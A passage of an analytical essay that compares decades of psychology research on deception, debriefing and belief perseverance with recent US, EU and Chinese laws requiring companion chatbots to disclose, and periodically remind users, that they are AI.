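# What research on deception and debriefing implies for rules that make chatbots say they are AI

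## Deception, debriefing and the comparison with chatbots

A non-human disclosure is a statement telling users that a chatbot is an AI, not a person. Lawmakers now require these disclosures, mainly for companion chatbots, which are built or used for an ongoing personal relationship. Some laws also require reminders, which repeat the disclosure, sometimes every hour or every three hours. Lawmakers reason that people will come to less harm if they know what they are talking to.

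Psychologists have worked with a similar idea for more than sixty years. Many of their experiments rely on deception, meaning that researchers give participants false information about the study or lead them to a false belief about it. Afterwards, in a step called debriefing, the researcher tells participants what was false, why they were deceived, and what the study was about. Since the 1970s psychologists have run experiments on debriefing to test whether learning the truth undoes the effects of the deception. Those experiments are relevant to the chatbot rules, though less directly than one might hope.

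### Why psychologists deceive: Milgram's experiment

Knowing what an experiment is testing may change how people behave, and predictions of behaviour can be badly wrong. The best-known example of both problems is *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), by the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram. Milgram asked 14 psychology students how many of 100 Americans would obey orders to give another person electric shocks up to 450 volts. Their average guess was 1.2. He then put 40 men from the New Haven area in that position, and 26 of them continued to 450 volts.

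The men had volunteered for a study of memory and learning. Milgram rigged a draw so that each man became the "teacher". The "learner", strapped into a chair in the next room, was an accountant Milgram had trained for the part. The teacher tested the learner on word pairs. For every wrong answer he had to press the next of 30 switches on a shock generator, and if he hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall. The generator was fake and the learner felt nothing, but nearly all the men believed the shocks were real. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Three had uncontrollable fits of nervous laughter, one so violent that the experimenter had to stop the session.

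If the men had known the generator was a prop, there would have been no conflict to observe. Most deception in psychology is much milder, but the justification is the same. Jarrett (2010), in *Psychology researchers aren't paying enough attention to debriefing their participants*, says that false test results and misleading accounts of a study's aims are common even in sedate research.

Most participants in Milgram's obedience experiments went home without learning the truth, although for years scholars read his paper to mean that they had been told. Its short passage headed "Interview and dehoax" describes a friendly reconciliation between participant and learner and an effort to reduce any remaining tension. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Studies*, draws on archival work covering all 24 experimental conditions and estimates that about 600 participants left believing that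 they had given real shocks. They were told a second false story: the labels on the machine were meant for small animals, so the learner had been in less pain than it seemed. One man who heard this story later searched the newspaper obituaries to see whether he had helped to kill the learner. Milgram withheld the truth because he was afraid that word would get round New Haven and spoil the rest of the study. Only participants in the last six conditions got a full and honest account.

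### Baumrind's objection and the rules that followed

The psychologist Diana Baumrind knew nothing of this when she attacked the experiment a year after its publication, basing her criticism on what Milgram had openly reported. In *Some thoughts on ethics of research*, Baumrind (1964) argued that participants have a right to expect the psychologist to show some concern for their welfare. She thought the procedures likely to do most harm in the long run were those that make people lose their dignity, their self-esteem or their "trust in rational authority", and that psychologists who use such procedures owe participants carefully planned reparations.

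Debriefing may relieve a participant's guilt by telling him the truth, but the same truth may damage his trust. When he learns that the shocks were fake, he also learns that a scientist at a respected university lied to him. Mills (1976), in *A Procedure for Explaining Experiments Involving Deception*, warned more generally that a debriefing can itself do harm unless the researcher conducts it with great care.

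Milgram replied that he had not expected such extreme tension, but according to Russell, he had predicted "extreme tension" in some participants in his research proposal of January 1961. Milgram also asked, as Macmillan's *The Aftereffects of Milgram’s Study* recounts, who would have objected if everyone had stopped at "slight shock". He could also point to a follow-up survey of his participants. *Baumrind’s Reflections on Her Landmark Ethical Analysis of Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* (2013) describes Baumrind as essentially reaffirming her objections some fifty years later, including that the experimenters had violated a role that rests on trust.

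Psychologists continued to use deception but put conditions on it. The American Psychological Association had issued ethical standards since 1953. By 1982 its principles called for investigators to inform participants about the nature of a study after collecting the data, and to try to remove any misconceptions. Athabasca University's *Principle H*, a teaching text built around that wording, explains why debriefing should be prompt. A participant who wrongly believes he has hurt someone, and learns the truth two weeks later, will have felt guilty all that time for no reason. The text discourages studies that maintain a deception over several sessions for the same reason.

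The current APA code, in the version that took effect in January 2017, has four main rules on deception:

- Psychologists may deceive only if the expected scientific, educational or applied value of the study justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible.
- They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
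- They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends.
- They must let participants withdraw their data once they know.

A separate standard on debriefing also requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to correct misconceptions they are aware of and to minimise any harm they discover. The association is revising the code, and its December 2024 draft keeps all four rules in substance. The programme for its August 2026 convention, APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, still listed a session on the "current draft".

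Milgram's study would probably fail the second of these rules, given what the 1961 proposal predicted. The code does make some allowance for his wish to keep later participants from learning about the deception. A researcher may delay the explanation until the last participant has finished if he takes reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm, but he plainly may not tell a second false story in the meantime. The review board at Swarthmore College generally requires an immediate debriefing but suggests sending the explanation later if participants might tell others about the study. It also recognises that the truth could sometimes hurt participants more than the deception did, for instance when a researcher chose them because of their weight.

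It is hard to say how well researchers follow the rules. Jarrett reports a survey by Donald Sharpe and Cathy Faye of articles published in 2006 and 2007. Only a third of those in a leading social psychology journal mentioned debriefing, as did fewer than one in ten in a journal on traumatic stress. Some of the researchers will have debriefed their participants without reporting it, and some of the studies will have involved no deception.

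### Correcting a belief and repairing a feeling

In 1976 the psychologist David Holmes published two articles on whether debriefing works, one on each of its two functions. Dehoaxing corrects the false belief, and desensitising is meant to remove bad feelings the study caused.

Telling one of the 26 men who pressed every switch that the learner received no shocks dehoaxes him, if he believes it. He no longer has an injured man on his conscience, but he now knows that he would have gone on hurting a stranger because someone in a grey coat told him to. Correcting the deception cannot remove that knowledge, because it is true. A researcher who wants to help him has to do something else, such as explaining how many others did the same or how strongly the situation pushed them. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Desensitizing* notes that such efforts do not always succeed, because participants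 may have become aware of unflattering behaviour of their own.

In one of Milgram's lesser-known conditions, debriefing served one of its two functions without the other. Participants brought a friend or relative, who secretly agreed to play the learner. The participants later learned the truth about the shocks. Russell quotes Milgram telling one participant who had obeyed to the end that they should now let the friend think the participant had known all along that the shocks were not real. The dehoaxing had worked, but Milgram proposed another lie because the friendship still needed protecting.

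Telling users "You are talking to an AI" is dehoaxing, because it corrects their belief about what they are talking to. By itself, this disclosure can ease grief, embarrassment or longing only to the extent that those feelings depend on that belief, and experiments are needed to find out how much they do.

### The deceived user and the informed user

In a deception study, the researcher plants a false belief in the participant and later removes it. The closest counterpart among chatbot users is the deceived user, who believes that the chatbot is human. She may have met it on a dating site or in a customer service window with a first name and a photograph. The company that runs the chatbot can correct her belief, usually through a notice on the screen or a line from the chatbot. The aim is to prevent the harms that follow from her mistake, such as trusting advice because she thinks a person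 gave it, or confiding in someone who does not exist.

Most users of an app sold as an AI companion presumably know that the chatbot is not human, even if they talk to it every evening and perhaps love it. Disclosure rules require the same sentence for these informed users as for deceived ones, but informed users do not hold the false belief it addresses. If the disclosure helps them, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by reminding them of a fact they lose sight of during a warm conversation. They may also hold other false beliefs, for example that the chatbot misses them while they are at work. "I am an AI" does not directly contradict that belief, so they can accept the disclosure and still think the chatbot misses them.

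| | Research participant | Deceived user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The cover story, such as real shocks | The chatbot is a person | None about whether it is a person |
| Who states the truth | The researcher | The company, by a notice or through the chatbot | The same |
| When | Usually once, after the session | At the start, during use, or both | The same, but the user already knows |
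| Harm to prevent | Guilt, distress, lasting false beliefs | Misplaced trust and confiding | Attachment that does harm, emotional dependence |

The last cell needs some definitions. Attachment is a lasting bond in which a person seeks out a partner for comfort and is distressed by losing that partner. Emotional dependence is relying on a chatbot to manage feelings so heavily that the user finds the reliance hard to control or it displaces other support. Someone can be attached without being dependent, as most people are to their friends. Both differ from closeness, which is how near a person feels to a conversation partner. Researchers usually have participants rate closeness just after a single conversation.

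Rules for companion chatbots mainly target attachment and dependence. Studies often measure closeness instead, because researchers can collect ratings of it in an afternoon, while a bond takes weeks or months to form. A participant who rates closeness to a chatbot at five out of seven after twenty minutes may never think of the chatbot again. If a label lowers that rating to four, it has had an effect, but the result doesn't show how the same label would affect someone in the second year of a relationship with a companion chatbot.

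### Where the comparison is weak

Debriefing and chatbot disclosure differ most clearly in timing. A researcher whose experiment depends on a false belief has to let it form and correct it afterward. A company has no such need, and can tell users in the first message that they are talking to an AI, before any false belief forms. Such a disclosure is more like informed consent, the explanation participants get before a study begins, than like debriefing. So if debriefing corrects beliefs poorly, that is evidence against telling people late, but it does not show whether telling them at the start works.

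A debriefing starts after the experiment has ended. The experimenter drops the role, and in Milgram's laboratory the learner came in for a reconciliation, so the participant could see that he was unharmed. After a chatbot's disclosure, the conversation continues in the same warm tone, and no actor drops a role. The participant's episode was also short, a single visit in Milgram's case, while a user may hear a reminder in the middle of a relationship that has lasted months. Debriefing research offers little on that situation, partly because ethical guidance discourages researchers from creating it.

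Researchers and chatbot companies also have different interests. A psychologist answers to a review board and a professional code, and gains nothing from a participant who keeps coming back. A company that runs a companion chatbot profits when users stay, so it has a reason to make the disclosure easy to overlook. But researchers can have a reason to withhold the truth too. Milgram risked losing the rest of his data if he was honest, and about 600 people went without the truth because of it. An ethics code also lets participants withdraw their data. A deceived user who has confided in a chatbot for three weeks can't take back what she told it just because it discloses that it is an AI.

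Finally, the false beliefs differ in kind. Milgram's participants were wrong about an event in the next room, and participants in the many studies that use false test results are wrong about their own abilities. A deceived chatbot user is wrong about who or what she is talking to. People may well give up some of these beliefs more easily than others.

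## What the disclosure laws require

California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. Whoever runs the bot can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that it is a bot. The law does not cover a bot that only keeps someone company, even if it fools them. Newer laws do cover such bots, and many of these laws also apply to users who were never fooled.

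### New York and California in 2025

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the operator, meaning the company that provides the companion, must notify users at the beginning of an interaction, but need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The notice may be spoken or written and need only tell users that they are not communicating with a human.

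An earlier bill would have required more than the enacted law. The New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), which Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced that March, prescribed the exact words of the notice and, for written notices, bold capitals of at least 16 points. The notice called the companion a computer program and ended, "It is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law omits that sentence. The omission leaves users less informed, because a user who believes that her companion misses her would have seen that belief contradicted on the screen.

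California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. If a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, the operator must give a clear notice that it is "artificially generated and not human". If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI even if a reasonable person would not be misled. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

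Early drafts of California's bill were closer to New York's rule. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed required a notice to all users at the start of every interaction and every three hours after that. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) summarises the July 2025 version, which still had both requirements. The final bill dropped the three-hour reminders for adults and required a notice to them only if the chatbot was likely to make people think it was human.

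### The laws of 2026

Many more states acted in 2026. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, list twelve states whose enacted laws set an interval for reminders:

- Colorado, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require them every three hours for all users.
- Connecticut, Georgia and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.
- Hawaii requires them every hour, for minors only.
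- California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them every three hours, for minors only.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) differs on Georgia, listing it among the states that require chatbots to remind all users every three hours. Maine and Utah require a disclosure but set no interval for repeating it.

Several of these laws are not yet in force. Washington's and Oregon's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Idaho's and Nebraska's on 1 July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York has required reminders for only thirteen months.

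California changed its approach to minors on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The legislature named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

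The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder for known minors. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must tell them, in language suited to a child, that they are dealing with an AI. Operators must reinforce the notice "periodically during extended interactions", but the law sets no interval. By default, it also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, so a child on those settings would never reach a three-hour reminder.

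On the face of the text, the old three-hour reminder ends six months before the new notice begins. The provision deleting the reminder has no start date, and California statutes without one normally take effect on the following 1 January. In the first half of 2027, a chatbot would have to notify a minor in California only if it would mislead a reasonable person. Another bill, SB 300, would have kept the reminder, but it went to the inactive file on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026).

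### The European Union, China and Congress

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers more systems than the American companion laws but requires less. Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, during the first interaction at the latest. Providers are exempt if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The article doesn't require reminders. It has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force a few days earlier, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026) but not this one.

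China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would require providers to tell users that they are interacting with an AI. Providers would also have to show pop-up reminders at first use, at each new login and whenever they detect signs of excessive dependence, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The final rules may differ.

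The US House of Representatives has passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to tell all users every three hours that they are not human. Gluck and Fryc report that two Senate bills had cleared committee by August 2026. The CHATBOT Act would require disclosure to all users, and the Youth AI Privacy Act would require it to minors. The GUARD Act, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, would go furthest by barring minors from AI companions and requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. In late October 2026 LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, still described the states as acting in place of the federal government. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

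The table compares the main rules. Connecticut's entry follows the summary in Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026).

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who is covered | First notice | Repeated | What it must convey | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law (2018) | Using a bot to mislead people for a sale or a vote | People in California, online | No set time | No | It is a bot | In force |
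| New York companion law | Providing an AI companion | All users | At the start, at most once a day | Every 3 hours | The user is not communicating with a human | In force |
| California SB 243, general rule | Chatbot would mislead a reasonable person | All users | No set time | No | Artificially generated, not human | In force |
| California SB 243, minors | Operator knows the user is a minor | Known minors | No set time | Every 3 hours | The same, plus a prompt to take a break | In force, apparently until 1 January 2027 |
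| California SB 1119 | Operator admits children | Under-18s, or everyone if the operator does not determine ages | No set time | "Periodically" | The child is dealing with an AI | Notice starts 1 July 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Providing a companion chatbot | All users, with stricter rules for minors | At the start | Every 3 hours, or every hour for minors | Artificially generated, not human | Starts 1 January 2027 |
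| Connecticut SB 5 | Chatbot could lead a reasonable person to think it human | All users | First use in 24 hours, or a permanent label | Every 3 hours, or every hour for minors, unless the label is permanent | The user is communicating with an AI companion | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI that interacts with people, unless this is obvious | Anyone who interacts with it | By the first interaction | No | The user is dealing with an AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |

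### Who gets a notice

New York and Washington require operators to notify every user of a companion chatbot, whatever the user believes. California's general rule and the EU's depend on whether people are likely to be fooled, so they partly distinguish users who are deceived from users who know they are talking to an AI. A company that sells an app as "your AI girlfriend" can argue that no reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. If a court agrees, the company does not have to notify an adult in California, even one who has been in love with the chatbot for two years. That result is sensible for a rule meant to correct false beliefs, but it does not address users' attachment to chatbots.

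The reasonable-person test also has a weakness, which is that it is based on an imaginary person of ordinary sense, while the actual user may be confused, very old or a child. A recital to the EU's AI Act says that providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, if the system is also meant for them. Connecticut partly addresses the problem with a broader test, which is whether the chatbot *could* lead a reasonable person to believe it is human, while California's test is whether it *would*.

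Whether a law applies also depends on how it defines a companion chatbot. California's definition covers systems capable of giving human-like responses, meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across conversations. Washington's is similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) contrasts both with Oregon's narrower definition, which is based on how a chatbot behaves and has more exceptions. A general assistant that remembers its users could well fall under California's definition even if nobody sells it as a companion. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that New York excludes systems that people use primarily for research, technical assistance or efficiency. An operator there therefore has more room to argue that its general assistant is exempt.

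These laws mostly exclude customer service bots. California exempts bots that companies use only for customer service. Washington exempts them only if they do not sustain a relationship and produce output likely to stir the user's emotions. A person who mistakes a shop's chatbot for a clerk therefore depends on more general rules, such as Article 50 in Europe, or California's 2018 law if the company meant to mislead her into buying something.

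### How soon and how often

New York, Washington and the EU specify when the first notice is due. California's general rule only requires the operator to give one. A company could presumably comply with a line at the top of the first chat, or perhaps with a label that stays on the screen.

Connecticut lets an operator either show a written notice throughout every interaction or notify users at the first interaction in any 24 hours and then at intervals. Either option satisfies the law, but users experience them very differently. A permanent label is there whenever someone begins to wonder whether they are talking to an AI, but people soon stop noticing it. A timed message interrupts people, including those who already know they are talking to an AI and who, some researchers argue, may be hurt by being reminded.

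Washington's law, *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), requires hourly notices to minors during "continuous interaction" but does not define the phrase, so it is also unclear when the hour should start. If a teenager stops chatting for twenty minutes to eat dinner, she may be continuing the same interaction when she returns, or she may be starting a new one, which would require a new opening notice.

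Legislators seem to have chosen the intervals between reminders by judgment. Washington's findings include no reason for choosing one hour or three. Gluck and Fryc list, among inactive bills, an Oklahoma proposal for reminders to minors every 30 minutes and a Maryland proposal for hourly reminders to everyone. The shorter interval for minors suggests that legislators think either that children forget they are talking to an AI sooner than adults do, or that long sessions are worse for children. Repeating the disclosure would address the first problem, but the second calls for giving children a reason to stop.

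### What the notice conveys and what the chatbot may claim

All the notices in the table concern what the chatbot is, and none has to cover whether it has feelings, remembers users with affection or wants them to come back. Some of the newest laws address those matters by restricting what the chatbot may claim.

Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, and from producing anything else that conflicts with the notice. The notice would do little good if the chatbot contradicted it. But a chatbot can tell an adult "I missed you today" without denying that it is artificially generated, so the rule probably doesn't prohibit such statements.

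For minors, Washington also requires reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from mimicking a romantic partnership, and from simulating loneliness or guilt when a child wants to end the conversation. From July 2027, SB 1119 will require California operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans output suggesting that a companion is human, is alive, experiences human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user, unless the operator has checked whether the user is a minor and has not found that they are. New York's existing notice rule stays in place.

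The idea in the discarded New York sentence has returned in another form. The 2025 bill would have required a notice telling every user, including adults, that the companion felt nothing. The 2026 law instead bars the companion from suggesting to a child that it has feelings. This avoids a problem with the bill, under which a chatbot could have declared its love in the same window as a notice that it could not feel any. But the restriction doesn't cover adults, and they don't get the notice either.

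It may be hard to tell what the restriction covers. LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck, who helped compile the tracker, as finding New York's prohibitions "broadly worded and somewhat undefined". For example, "I'm sorry to hear that" is ordinary politeness, but a strict reader could take it as a claim to feel sorrow.

### The harms lawmakers had in mind

The 2018 law was aimed mainly at fraud, so it applies only to bots that mislead people to get a sale or a vote. Disclosure suits that harm well because the deception depends on the victim not knowing they are talking to a bot. It will do little against determined swindlers, who are very unlikely to add the notice.

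The opening notice, the reasonable-person test and Washington's ban on claiming to be human all target the mistaken belief that a chatbot is a person. They address that harm directly, and the remaining question is how well people take in and believe what they read.

The case for reminders is less straightforward when the concern is emotional dependence. Washington's legislature found that when minors use companion chatbots, there is a greater risk that the systems "may blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction", and it listed emotional dependency among the possible results. If the blurring causes dependence, reminding users that the chatbot is an AI should reduce it. But a user who knows she is talking to an AI already makes that distinction. Her dependence is better explained by another of the legislature's findings, that these chatbots can imitate "empathy, affection,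 or intimacy". If people become dependent because of the imitation, telling them that it comes from an AI may change very little, and limits on the chatbot's behaviour look more promising.

New York's governor gave the reminders another purpose. Her announcement, published by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists them under the heading "Interrupt extended use". If the interruption itself helps, the wording hardly matters, and a message suggesting a glass of water might work as well as one about artificial intelligence. SB 243's reminder for minors both suggests a break and says that the chatbot is AI, so even if it worked, nobody could tell which part was responsible.

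Self-harm is the gravest of the four harms and the one disclosure is least suited to prevent. Adam Raine was using a product that its maker openly sells as AI, so a notice saying so would presumably have told him nothing new. Legislators presented SB 243 as a response to emotional manipulation by chatbots, particularly in how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law addresses this most directly through a separate duty to maintain a crisis protocol, which refers such users to a hotline or text line. New York and Washington have similar duties. SB 1119 adds that if an operator finds a credible and imminent threat to a child, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

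The link between disclosure and harm could also matter in court. Under SB 243, a person who suffers an injury "as a result of" a violation may sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. If the violation is a missing notice, the plaintiff has to argue that the notice would have made a difference. A user who thought the chatbot was human can say that she would never have confided in a machine, but a user who became dependent on a chatbot she knew was an AI has a much harder case, because the company can answer that she already knew what the notice would have said.

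### A right to know, vulnerability and family law

One argument for disclosure is that people have a right to know whether they are talking to a person, even if knowing prevents none of these harms. Baumrind similarly thought research participants had a right to the psychologist's concern. Washington's legislature appeals to something like this when it lists "user dignity" among its aims. On this view, a disclosure succeeds once the user understands it. Whether she then stays as attached as before is her own affair, so an experiment showing that labels leave attachment unchanged would not count against the label.

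This seems to me the best argument for an opening notice and for requiring a truthful answer whenever a user asks, but it is a weaker argument for reminders. An adult who knows that her companion is an AI already has what the right entitles her to, and reminding her adds nothing unless she has forgotten. A defender of reminders could reply that users do forget, but then the argument depends on evidence about what they keep in mind.

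In *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps* (2025), Julian De Freitas and Glenn Cohen argue that such apps can foster strong attachments, and single out two dangers. One is ambiguous loss, the grief people feel when an AI companion changes or disappears though nobody has died. The other is dysfunctional dependence, in which people keep using an app despite recognising that it is bad for them. Both can affect people who know the app is an AI. De Freitas and Cohen also treat vulnerability as dependent on context, so a person's circumstances can matter as much as membership of a protected group.

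Most of the state laws set protections by age rather than vulnerability. In Washington, a cheerful seventeen-year-old will get an hourly notice and protection from chatbots that feign heartbreak. A recently widowed man of fifty will get a notice every three hours and no such protection, though he may be in far more danger. Still, legislators have a strong reason to use age, because companies can check it. To identify lonely or bereaved users, a company would have to monitor conversations for signs of distress, and it might then use what it learned to keep those users talking. China's draft accepts this monitoring and its risk by tying reminders to signs of excessive dependence.

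In *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law* (2025), the legal scholar Clare Huntington argues that regulators can learn from how the law treats close human relationships, which can sustain people but also expose them to harm. The comparison is useful because family law seldom relies on information alone. A wife whose husband controls her money and threatens her when she tries to leave usually knows what he is like. The law helps her by restraining his conduct and giving her a way to leave. Washington's ban on chatbots that feign abandonment when a child tries to say goodbye follows much the same logic, which also applies to adults.

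The analogy has limits. A husband has interests of his own that a court must weigh against his wife's, whereas a companion chatbot belongs to a company with commercial interests. Family law also assumes that both parties can be held to their promises. If a company closes a companion app, the user may lose a relationship that matters a great deal to her, and none of the notices in the table would have warned her.

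## Experiments on whether debriefing corrects false beliefs

To find out whether a debriefing works, researchers have to measure the false belief afterwards. They compare debriefed participants with people who never heard the falsehood, or with people who heard it but have not yet been debriefed. Debriefed participants often still lean towards the claim they now know is false. Psychologists call this the perseverance effect, in which a belief or impression continues to influence people after they learn that its basis was false.

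### False scores on a suicide-note test

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) is the classic demonstration. In two experiments, 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, a task the researchers presented as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. The researchers assigned scores at random, so whether a participant heard that she had succeeded or failed did not depend on her answers.

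Some participants then received an outcome debriefing, in which the researcher explained that the feedback was false. Women who had been told that they succeeded still rated their ability higher, and expected better results in future, than women who had been told that they failed. They did so even though they now knew that their scores were random and gave them no reason to change their opinion of themselves. Observers who had watched both the test and the debriefing also kept their false impressions of the participant.

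Ross and colleagues also tested a process debriefing, in which the researcher also explains how false beliefs survive correction. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) describes it as more effective than the standard version at removing the effects of the false scores.

### How a belief outlives its evidence

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, looked for the cause in what people do before the debriefing. People who learn something surprising tend to look for an explanation. A student who hears that she is good at spotting real suicide notes may recall that her friends bring her their troubles. When the researcher tells her the score was false, she still has that memory, and it still seems a good reason to think herself perceptive.

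To test the idea, Anderson and colleagues gave Stanford students made-up files on two firefighters, one successful and one a failure. Half the students read that the successful man preferred risky choices on a written test, and the other half read that he preferred cautious ones. Either pattern is easy to explain, since a good firefighter could be someone who runs into burning buildings or someone who weighs the danger first.

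In the second of the two experiments, 20 students never learned that the files were fictitious, 20 learned it, and 20 learned it only after writing an explanation of the pattern they had seen. All 60 then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new test items.

Without a debriefing, students who had seen the daring hero expected good firefighters to choose risk 42 percentage points more often than bad ones. Students who had seen the cautious hero expected good firefighters to choose it 39 points less often, a gap of about 81 points between the two groups. Debriefing cut that gap to 36 points among students who had written nothing, but only to 68 among those who had written an explanation. Each figure is based on only ten people per version of the files, but the effect of writing an explanation was statistically significant.

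In interviews afterwards, the students could describe the debriefing accurately, and none suspected that it was another trick. They thought the fictitious files had little to do with the truth about firefighters, which they now felt they knew. One student who had seen the version with the daring hero warned the researchers that the opposite version would fail, since "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative". Anderson and colleagues concede that such persistence is not always unreasonable, because even invented evidence can draw attention to a real cause. But the two groups of students had reached opposite conclusions, so at least one group was wrong.

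Psychologists still disagree about how much of the effect comes from explanations. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, a doctoral thesis (Miketta, 2018), reviews the rival accounts. The account that people hold on to beliefs they like is incomplete, because false news of failure persists as well as false news of success. But wishes do seem to have some influence. In one study the thesis describes, people who received a false bad score stopped believing it more readily than observers gave up their low opinion of them. In another, participants who only imagined an outcome kept believing in it as much as those who explained it, so a vivid idea may be enough to sustain a belief.

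Other results support the idea that people keep false beliefs because they have thought of explanations for them. Participants who counted backwards from 200 in threes between hearing a false result and hearing its correction kept less of the false belief, presumably because they had less chance to think of reasons for it.

A deceived chatbot user has far more time than that to form explanations. Over three weeks she may have concluded that her correspondent avoids video calls because he is shy, and that he answers at four in the morning because he works nights. If she then reads that he is an AI, her reasons for thinking him shy do not vanish at once. But the disclosure also gives her a better explanation for the missing video calls and the replies at four in the morning. The women in the suicide-note study had no such replacement, because they learned that their scores meant nothing but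 not how perceptive they really were. Greenspan and Loftus list an alternative account of events among the things that make corrections more effective.

McFarland, Cheam and Buehler also addressed the lack of a replacement in a 2007 study of debriefing. A participant who hears only that her score was false may assume that the test was sound and that she has a true score. According to Miketta, they suggested that she keeps wondering what it is and unintentionally starts her guess from the false score. Their revised outcome debriefing also tells her that the test itself was not real, so she has no true score to guess.

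Greenspan and Loftus list this kind of debriefing among the revisions that tend to remove the effects of false feedback better than a standard debriefing does. Miketta calls it "allegedly" the most effective kind, basing her doubts on her own experiments on mood and self-esteem.

A chatbot's disclosure can leave the same gap. A user who reads that a profile "uses AI" may conclude that a real man is using it to fix his spelling. New York requires a message telling the user that they are not communicating with a human, which is closer to the revised debriefing because it rules out a real man writing the messages.

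### Naming the false detail

False scores concern a person's own abilities, which are hard to check. Greenspan and Loftus instead studied false beliefs about an event, whose details are more definite. They showed students a 45-second video in which a thief steals a wallet from a man's bag while a woman in a grey jacket shouts at him. Some students then answered questions that falsely described the jacket as red and the stolen item as a camera.

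In the first study, with 373 students, a research assistant debriefed the misled students in person by reading them a typical debriefing script. It explained that the study had contained misinformation and why, but not which details were false. Five days later, 75% of the misled students who had first said the jacket was red said so again. For the camera, the figure was 63%. Their confidence had dropped a little, so the debriefing may have caused some doubt, but the study had no comparison group of misled students who weren't debriefed.

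The second study, with 439 students, had both such a group and an enhanced debriefing. The enhanced script explained how memory errors arise, described their consequences in cases of mistaken identification, and reassured students that such errors are normal. It also stated that the item in the video had not been a camera. Greenspan and Loftus deliberately left the jacket out of the script to test whether naming a detail made a difference. The table shows how many of the misled students who first gave a false answer gave it again about eight days later.

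| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen item (named in the enhanced version) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Jacket colour (not named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

Among students who got the enhanced debriefing, those who had been misled were no longer significantly more likely than the others to say that the thief took a camera. But they still remembered a red jacket, a false detail that the debriefing script left out. The script's general lesson about memory and how people come to believe false things therefore did almost nothing to correct that belief.

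Naming the false details may not be enough by itself either. Greenspan and Loftus did not test this in an otherwise ordinary debriefing, and they note that earlier researchers who named false details did not always succeed.

Students could not tell how well their debriefing had worked. Both debriefed groups gave an average rating of 4.4 on a five-point scale when asked whether the information had explained well what happened in the experiment. They also had to stay on each page for several seconds, so they could not just click through. Similarly, if users tell a company that its AI notice is clear, the company learns little about what they will believe a week later.

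### Vaccines, elections and toilets

In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested debriefings on topics that people argue about. They first repeated two published experiments, on COVID-19 vaccines and on election fraud, with 1,827 Americans. Some participants read misinformation and answered questions before the debriefing, others read it and answered after the debriefing, and a placebo group read harmless material.

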